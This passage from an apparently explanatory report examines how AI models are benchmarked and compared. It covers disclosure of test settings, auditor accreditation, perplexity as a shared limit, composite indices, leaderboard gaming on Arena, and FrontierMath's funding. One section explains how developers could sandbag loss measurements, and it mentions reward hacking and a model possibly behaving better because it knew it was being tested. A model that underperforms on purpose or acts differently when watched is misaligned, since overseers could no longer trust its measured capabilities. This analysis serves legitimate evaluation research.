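Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat the run. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

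The 5% threshold does not account for chance, and two extra right answers on a 30-question test such as AIME would be enough to cross it. Where both the developer and a third party had reported a score, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the third parties. But developers publish some settings in footnotes and model cards, so part of that gap probably comes from settings the repository did not collect.

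The cards have no grades or pass mark. Reuel and colleagues want to make omissions visible, not to enforce a rule. This makes the system easier to accept, but a company that doesn't mind a blank field can leave it blank.

### What disclosure can repair

Suppose two evaluators test different models on SWE-bench Verified and publish everything, including the result of each task. A reader could remove some of the differences between the runs, but not others:

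| Setting | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Can a reader remove the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 477 | 500 | Yes, by comparing the 477 shared tasks |
| Way of combining trials | average | best of five | Yes, if the individual trials are in the file |
| Reasoning effort | high | maximum | No |
| Scaffold | command line only | developer's own | No |

The first two differences concern how the evaluators selected and added up results they already had. The other two changed what the models did, so someone has to run at least one model again to compare them. On tests of agents, where the scaffold can matter most, readers mainly learn from disclosure that they shouldn't compare the results. That is useful, but a buyer still wouldn't know which model was better.

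### Dividing the work: the clearinghouse

A September 2026 Federation of American Scientists proposal by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh would divide the work between government and private auditors. A federal Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse would accredit the auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, and the clearinghouse, rather than the companies themselves, would choose each company's auditor.

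An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and under this plan the client could not reward leniency with more work. The common fund in Tech Policy Press's plan would also choose the assessors, under an independent non-profit. The plan cites the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose auditor missed or tolerated fraud, as an example of the harm financial ties can do.

Garcia and Siegel Singh chose private auditors partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. An agency under political pressure might do less damage by supervising testers than by testing models itself. But the clearinghouse would face the same pressure. It would also decide who could work as an auditor and who got each job, so the plan would take power from AI companies without spreading it very widely.

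The opt-in fee is another weakness, since a company that expected a bad result could stay out. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". An accredited auditor's approval might reassure the public even if the auditor had looked at the wrong risks.

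Accreditation also sets a standard for auditors, but not necessarily for the tests they run. To make the auditors' results comparable, the clearinghouse would have to prescribe a protocol as well, which would bring it much closer to the single standard-setter that many critics want to avoid.

### Changing the test but keeping the rules

Some of these objections apply to a fixed set of questions but not to a fixed way of running them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, keeps a public dashboard of model scores. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that CAIS replaced SWE-bench Verified when leading models approached the top of the scale, and that it tests every model in a uniform set-up. NIST's new programme, which PYMNTS describes as using blind datasets, could also replace its questions without changing who runs the tests.

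Wohnig and colleagues want one unified approach to trustworthy evaluation. They can accept that benchmarks stop being useful over time and still defend a common standard, because new benchmarks can follow much the same rules, as new school exam papers do every year.

A good protocol doesn't fix bad questions, however. CAIS had switched to a test in which OpenAI later found about 200 broken tasks, and its uniform set-up could not stop those tasks from distorting its scores. An evaluator that changes tests therefore has to audit the new one first. It also has to run some older models on the new test, because 40% on a harder test may reflect more ability than 80% on the old one.

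Whoever runs the comparison also decides when to change the test, and the timing can help one developer and hurt another. The Decoder's suspicion about OpenAI's motives would apply to any company that retired a test it competed on. An evaluator with no model to sell would have less to gain, and it could announce in advance the conditions for replacing a test, such as when the differences between the top three models' scores fall within the margin of error.

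## Whether one measure can compare every developer's models

Evaluators could stop replacing their tests every few months if they had a measure that didn't saturate or depend on prompts and scaffolds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and to use it in setting shared limits on development. Anthropic replied 12 days later that prediction is only part of what makes a model capable, and that developers should also track a composite index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

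### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, and at every point it gives each possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator shows the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in the test text, the evaluator takes minus the natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is the loss, and perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to that power:

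- loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*
- perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22. The loss is their average, 0.84, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.3. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

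OpenAI runs this test on base models. These have learned to predict a huge collection of text, in a long first stage called pretraining, but haven't yet been trained to be useful assistants. The test text is code from OpenAI's own software, which the company keeps out of the training data because a model can predict memorised text almost perfectly. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019 and has used internal code for every model from GPT-3.5 on.

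The figures OpenAI published are losses, not perplexities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. In perplexity, OpenAI's models improved from 2.69 with GPT-3.5 to 2.14 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The change is numerically small for four years' work, but OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

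Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at losses of 0.68 to 0.7, where a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one half, but he doesn't know what they will be. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator could therefore conclude from a loss of 0.69 that a model predicts code better than its predecessors, but couldn't tell whether it could help someone make a weapon.

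### What OpenAI would use it for

OpenAI's September proposal asked for shared ways of measuring progress towards automated AI research. The November essay calls for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in its main passage, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would not cross the first limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

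According to 机器之心, OpenAI chose this measure because it sums up broad ability in one number and is harder to saturate than an ordinary benchmark. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a later training stage that teaches a model by rewarding good outputs and may bring its own risks.

Perplexity also avoids many of the problems with launch announcements. The evaluator doesn't have to choose tools, a scaffold, a number of trials or a rule for reading the answer. The evaluator doesn't have to set a level of reasoning effort either, because step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to an OpenAI statement reported by overfeed.news. The main remaining choices are the test text, how much earlier text the model sees before each prediction, and the unit for the result.

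### Why the unit matters

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. One tokenizer might treat "chocolate" as a single token, while another splits it into "choc" and "olate". After "choc", the token "olate" is very easy to predict. A model with smaller tokens therefore gets a lower average loss per token, even if it is no better at predicting the text as a whole.

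Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text, which is about 1,000 characters of English:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Perplexity | 2.72 | 3.32 |
| Total loss, in nats | 250 | 240 |
| Bits per byte | 0.361 | 0.346 |

A nat is the unit of loss when the calculation uses natural logarithms. Model A has the better perplexity, but Model B has the lower total loss, so it predicts the text as a whole better. Evaluators can correct for this mismatch by reporting bits per byte. They divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which is the same for every model, and by ln 2 (0.693) to convert nats into bits. Bits per byte also measures how far a model could compress the text. An ideal compression program using Model B's predictions would need about 346 bits to store the 1,000 bytes, which normally take up 8,000 bits.

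Differences in token counts affect perplexity scores enough to matter in practice. When *The weighted perplexity benchmark* corrected open models' scores for these differences, some perplexities rose by more than 20%. DeepSeek V2's rose from 3.98 to 4.30. The largest change, 21.6%, was for a Mixtral model, whose family used 13.8% more tokens than the reference models on the same text.

Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to a limit on uncorrected perplexity than they are. Three people at OpenAI replied that the company had not made a specific proposal yet and that correcting for the difference was easy. The arithmetic is easy, but a shared standard would have to require the correction.

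The same problem may affect OpenAI's own figures. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's published loss of 0.904 would then understate its improvement over GPT-4.

### Two companies, two sets of code

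Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, responded for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called OpenAI's disclosure a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But each company measures loss on its own code, so their numbers are on different scales.

According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. Putting both companies' figures on one chart would make Claude 1 look far better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released more than three years later. Differences in tokenizers probably explain only part of the gap. Some code is also much more repetitive than other code, and therefore easier to predict.

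oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that readers can compare only the slopes of the two curves. Even that is difficult. From March 2023 to November 2026, Anthropic's loss fell by 24% (from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2) and OpenAI's by 16% (from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra). But no model could predict everything in a text, such as the name a programmer happened to give a variable, so loss has a floor that depends on the text. If the floor were 0.10 for Anthropic's code and 0.50 for OpenAI's, both companies would have covered about 36% of the distance to it. Different floors would make either company look faster.

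Using a shared text would remove this problem. Ivanov has already tried this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models. He corrected for differences between tokenizers and used nine datasets of web pages, code and other text, all newer than the models' training data. He grouped the datasets into three mixes, and the models' perplexities on the three correlated strongly.

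This result partly answers a criticism from the philosopher Toby Ord, who argued that a test on code might exaggerate recent progress because developers now train models more heavily on code. Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference to his main conclusion. Ord also worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

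A common scale for prediction is therefore technically possible, at least for open models. Testing closed models would require access to their base models, which companies rarely offer to the public, and text that none of the companies had trained on. Newly written code would work for one round of tests. A private collection of text could be reused for longer if the developers never saw it.

### What the loss leaves out

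Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection is to using it as a limit, and one of his main reasons is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reproduces the figures behind this argument. The last column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks:

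| Model | Loss on its developer's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A buyer who ranked those two models by loss would also wrongly place GPT-4.5 above o3.

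Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress a loss figure would miss. He fitted a line to predict a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, progress under a cap on loss would continue at about half its usual speed, or faster if developers put more effort into the later stages. But loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores, so loss may still be a reasonable guide when comparing models of about the same age.

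The two kinds of measure have also diverged on OpenAI's recent progress. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), which analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching change.

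METR researchers' tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output, for instance to reason before answering. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI may have made most of its progress this way before 2026 and more of it through pretraining afterwards, which could keep the overall rate fairly steady.

A post in gw's Shortform (2026) on the forum LessWrong suggests why the loss itself fell so suddenly. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so the 2026 models may have benefited from two years of research all at once. If so, the new slope would be a poor basis for forecasting. The two explanations are compatible, and both are reasons not to judge a company's progress from its loss curve alone.

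### Making a model look worse

A limit on loss would give developers a reason to sandbag, or make their models look weaker than they are, and Anthropic thinks this would be easy. As 机器之心 explains, a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training objectives, or format the test data differently from the training data. These changes could raise the loss without making the finished product worse, and customers don't pay for a low loss. The developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results to get a lower score on a composite index, and an auditor would be more likely to notice.

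In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns it zero probability, so the model's perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. In the comments on his own post, Davidmanheim argues that perplexity would be harder to game than most alternatives, though he agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple. If readers instead used perplexity to rank products, developers would want a low figure and might train on code that resembled the test. A standard that served both purposes would have to guard against developers artificially raising or lowering the figure.

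Anthropic also fears that a cap on pretraining would make AI less safe. Developers would probably use smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase a score instead of doing the task properly. As evidence, Anthropic gave results from automated audits of four models given the same later training. The score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest.

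Anthropic acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and might have behaved better for that reason. Pachocki has the opposite worry, that better pretraining will make models harder to audit. Both companies could be right, so a limit would need to cover both stages of training.

### Reactions from outside

METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed OpenAI's figures and called perplexity "a natural metric to track" for many possible schemes to limit the pace of development. Another METR employee, speaking personally, preferred it to a limit on computing power, because AI research now speeds up partly by using computers more efficiently. Both comments appear in Don't Worry About the Vase, which argues that companies' numbers need not be comparable at first, as long as each company's own models can be compared with one another. Such numbers could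 be enough for a company that wants to limit its own progress, but they would not help anyone choose between Claude and GPT.

Andrew O'Shei, in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026), objects that perplexity "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key", a code that lets software use an online service. He would instead test how models complete tasks and whether they stay within their access limits. This is a fair criticism of perplexity as a safety test, but his alternative would bring back scaffolds, budgets and all the other settings that make results hard to compare.

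Computing power can be measured in the same unit for every developer's models, and several laws use it as a threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. But according to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that were the most capable of their time. Better algorithms had allowed Anthropic to get more ability from the same amount of computing. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, which would cover more models but would not make computing power a better measure of what they can do.

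### Linking tests that different models took

A measure of the finished product has to use the results of actual tasks, but two models may have few tests in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different papers. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, the index puts models and benchmarks on the same scale and can score a model from any subset of the tests.

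In a simple form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with ability. The software looks for the values that best fit all the known results.

Suppose *a* is 1 for two benchmarks, called Easy and Hard. An old model takes only Easy and scores 50%. A newer model takes both, scoring 73% on Easy and 50% on Hard. The latest model takes only Hard and scores 73%. A model scores 73% when its ability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, so the newer model is one unit above the old one, and the latest model is one unit above the newer one. The latest model is therefore two units above the old one, though they never took the same test. The formula predicts the latest model would score 88% on Easy.

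The link depends entirely on the model that took both tests. If that model's training data had included Hard's questions and it scored 73% on Hard as a result, Hard would appear no harder than Easy. The latest model would then drop by a whole unit on the scale, though it had not changed. With many benchmarks and models, one such mistake matters much less, but widespread contamination could still distort the scale.

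The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability and that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model. A model that is excellent at programming but poor at medicine doesn't fit these assumptions well, and its score will depend on which tests it took. Selective reporting can distort the index too, since a model with scores only on its best tests would appear more able than an equally good model with a complete record. Differences in test settings also affect an index that accepts results from several organisations.

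In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. About a week later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. Small leads on this scale mean little because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, a score of about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

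On Anthropic's internal version of the index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, according to 机器之心. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up but OpenAI's in the publicly available one. That difference alone might account for the three-point lead, so a composite index still needs an agreed testing protocol.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how fast progress appears to be. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, possibly because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. Progress could therefore appear to speed up or stay steady, depending on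 how closely the tests match what developers are training for.

### Averaging one evaluator's runs

Artificial Analysis avoids the problem of missing results by running every test in its Intelligence Index itself. It then averages the scores, giving each of the index's four fields equal weight. Readers can follow this calculation more easily than Epoch AI's, and a developer can't improve its score by keeping a bad result private. But Artificial Analysis can't easily add an old model that is no longer sold, whereas Epoch AI can use results from when the model was available.

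An unweighted average counts ten points in one field the same as ten points in another. Suppose one model scores 80 in programming, 60 in office work, 60 in science and 40 in general knowledge, while another scores 55, 55, 65 and 65. Both average 60. If programming counted double, the first model would lead by 64 to 59. A software company and a newspaper could reasonably want different weights, and more careful testing would not show which was right.

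Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. If every model scores between 90 and 92 in one field and between 20 and 70 in another, the second field will almost entirely determine the ranking. So as models approach the maximum score on some tests, what an index mainly measures can change even if its formula stays the same.

The two indices seem to have disagreed about the leading models of autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index but had the highest ECI score until Fable 5.2 came out. It was therefore ahead of Fable 5.1 on the ECI, if Epoch AI had scored Fable 5.1 by then. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have cited a respected index to show that its own model was better.

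## Whether it matters who runs and pays for the tests

Anthropic tested its own models in a better set-up than it used for OpenAI's. Choices like this make people suspicious of any comparison by a company that sells one of the models, and many conclude that only outsiders should run the tests.

Critics of developers' scores often treat three different faults as one. The first is reporting a false score, meaning one that the model didn't earn in the test the developer describes. If a model scores 70%, 74% and 78% in three runs, a developer that reports 82% is lying. The second is selective publication, where every score is true but the developer leaves out the bad ones, for example by reporting only the 78%. The third is using favourable settings, which give the model an advantage that its rivals or customers don't get, such as ten attempts at each question when rivals get one.

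### Do developers report false scores?

Epoch AI checked this for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. For each of eight developers, it took the best model that had both a published score and a score from Epoch's own testing, and compared the two.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
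| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. Mistral had not published a score, so its figure is another evaluator's result that the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points upward. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, at least six of the seven would be higher only about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence of a slight upward bias, which would matter only when comparing models with almost equal scores.

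The comparison could easily have missed a small exaggeration, because a difference had to reach about four to six points to count as significant. Epoch AI's margins of error seem mostly to reflect which questions happened to be in the test, and that affects both scores equally. Comparing the scores question by question would be a stricter check, but developers would have to publish their models' answers.

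The main known exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic and Epoch AI reported scores ten points apart, probably because they used different settings. It is not in the table because Epoch AI included only one model per developer.

GPQA Diamond is also a test on which one would expect different testers to agree. The model needs no tools or scaffold, and the harness only has to read the letter of the model's answer. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test cheaply, so a developer that invented a score would probably get caught. But on tests of agents, two honest evaluators can get results many points apart. Agreement also can't rule out contamination, since a model that had memorised the questions would do equally well for both testers.

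Epoch AI's results are therefore fairly good evidence that large developers don't lie about tests that outsiders can repeat, but they aren't evidence about tests only the developer can run, such as those in the eight "internal" rows of OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra.

### Publishing the best of several scores

A developer can inflate its score without lying by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose it enters identical copies of one model in a ranking. The model's true score is 1,200, but each copy is equally likely to score 1,190 or 1,210 by chance. A single copy averages 1,200. With two copies, at least one scores 1,210 three times out of four, so the better score averages 1,205. With five copies, the best score averages about 1,209.

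Real errors have no such ceiling. If they follow a bell curve with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score among 10 identical copies will average about 15 points above the true score, and the highest among 27 about 20.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this was happening on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

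The researchers combined records of two million contests with data they collected from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 unreleased versions of Meta's models, all in the month before it launched Llama 4, and 10 of Google's. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for images. They found no unreleased models from university laboratories. The site let developers see each version's score privately and did not require them to publish it.

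Singh and colleagues couldn't see those private scores, so they estimated the advantage with a simulation and an experiment on the real site. The simulation is hard to rely on, because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In the experiment, two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

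### The operators' reply

LMArena rejected most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed, and that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can still exploit the noise by choosing the higher of two scores.

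Their better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release. Suppose luck has raised the chosen version's score by 20 points after 1,000 votes. If 3,000 new votes come in and the site pools them with the old ones, the 20 points shrink to about five. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as more people vote. A model rated 11 points above another would be expected to win fewer than 52% of their contests. The advantage from luck is therefore probably small in the long run, though it is largest just after launch, when journalists are most likely to report the ranking.

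A developer gains a more lasting advantage if its versions really differ in how much voters like them. LMArena sees this as a service, since a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers learn to please the site's voters without making their models better in general. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not hold for live votes.

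If such data helps, it matters who gets it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. LMArena objected that open models' share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% given in the paper. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding models whose weights anyone can download brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

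The two sides also disagree about favouritism. Singh and colleagues say that only some developers knew about private testing. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that every developer could use it. LMArena was defending its own product, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose that Cohere had entered models in the ranking.

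Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three, but it did neither. Its April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions privately and withdraw any of them. However, Arena now labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or keep the result private. These rules guard quite well against lucky scores, but readers still don't learn how many versions a developer tried.

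### Meta's Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because the model they could use seemed no better than others ranked below it. Meta had apparently entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the operators' statement. They said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of their policy was not what they expected from developers. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, promised to test the downloadable version, and said they were changing their rules. Under Arena's 2026 rules, a developer that wants a public ranking before release must confirm in writing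 that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the released version.

An outside organisation ran this test, and there is no sign that anyone falsified a vote, but Meta chose the model. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, Meta's own score for Llama 4 Maverick was within three points of Epoch AI's. Of these two results, Meta's own would have informed readers better than the outside organisation's.

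### Rankings that developers pay for

Arena has since become a large business. In September 2025 it began selling AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of models' performance, based on its users' votes. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

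Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. These reports contain no evidence that paying customers get higher scores from Arena. Its users cast the votes, and it publishes its ranking code and some of its data. But Arena still decides how many private versions it can handle, how often each model appears and when to retire it. Because Arena sells to the developers it ranks, it has a reason to keep the largest ones happy when it makes those decisions.

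### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Non-profit evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Epoch AI announced its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at its core. OpenAI owned these problems and could see nearly all the solutions.

Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train its models on the material.

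Even if OpenAI kept that promise, its engineers could have gained an advantage by studying the problems and adjusting a scaffold or prompt to suit them. There is no evidence that they did, but rivals had no such opportunity.

Epoch AI admitted that it had communicated badly and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started work. It also prepared 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. For a later, harder set, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20.

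Such a holdout lets Epoch AI check whether access helps. If an OpenAI model did much better on the 28 shared problems than on the 20 held-out ones, readers would have reason to be suspicious. But 20 problems are too few for a precise check, because a model that solves 30% of such problems on average could easily score from 10% to 50% on a set that small.

Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. In 2026 Google DeepMind had Epoch AI evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on the benchmark, part of which OpenAI, a competitor, could read in advance.

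In June 2026 Epoch AI released a major update to address errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Errors on this scale could distort scores regardless of who paid for the benchmark. An audit of the questions could have found them, but a check for conflicts of interest would not have.

### Rules for evaluators

Since the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch AI has published its rules for working with companies. It wants full editorial control over anything it publishes, and commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients. It also lists its larger engagements, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI and a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI.

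It also discloses that its diversified portfolio includes semiconductor and AI stocks. These give it a small financial interest in good news about AI generally, but probably little reason to favour one developer over another. An evaluator that held shares mainly in one developer would have a much more serious conflict of interest.

Other evaluators take different positions on payment. METR refuses AI companies' money, so it can't lose them as paying clients, but it can still lose access to their models. Apollo Research favours fair payment, which could support more testing but makes it more important to know who can end the contract.

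Companies often choose and pay their own evaluators. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, an article on an expert report for the state, notes that leading AI companies usually evaluate their own models or hire contractors to do it. The companies in the White House Accord will also hire their own auditors. Demand for audits could grow quickly because California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

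Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. Suppose ten firms can audit a model and one is known to be strict. If developers choose, the strict firm will get little work, which gives the other nine a reason to be lenient. The proposed federal clearinghouse would avoid this by assigning the auditors, even though developers would still pay. An evaluator chosen by the developer can partly protect its independence by taking a fixed fee in advance and keeping the right to publish whatever it finds.

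### Which faults independence cures

Outside testing works best against false scores. An evaluator repeats the test, and if the results differ greatly, the developer has to explain why. The evaluator doesn't have to be perfectly independent. A rival company could do it, provided that it published its logs and others could repeat the work.

Outside testing does less to address favourable settings. In 2025 Epoch AI measured a lower FrontierMath score for o3 than the best one OpenAI had announced. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI as saying that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems (an older version of the benchmark had 180 and a newer one had 290). ARC Prize, which had tested an early version of o3, said the released model was a different one, tuned for use in products.

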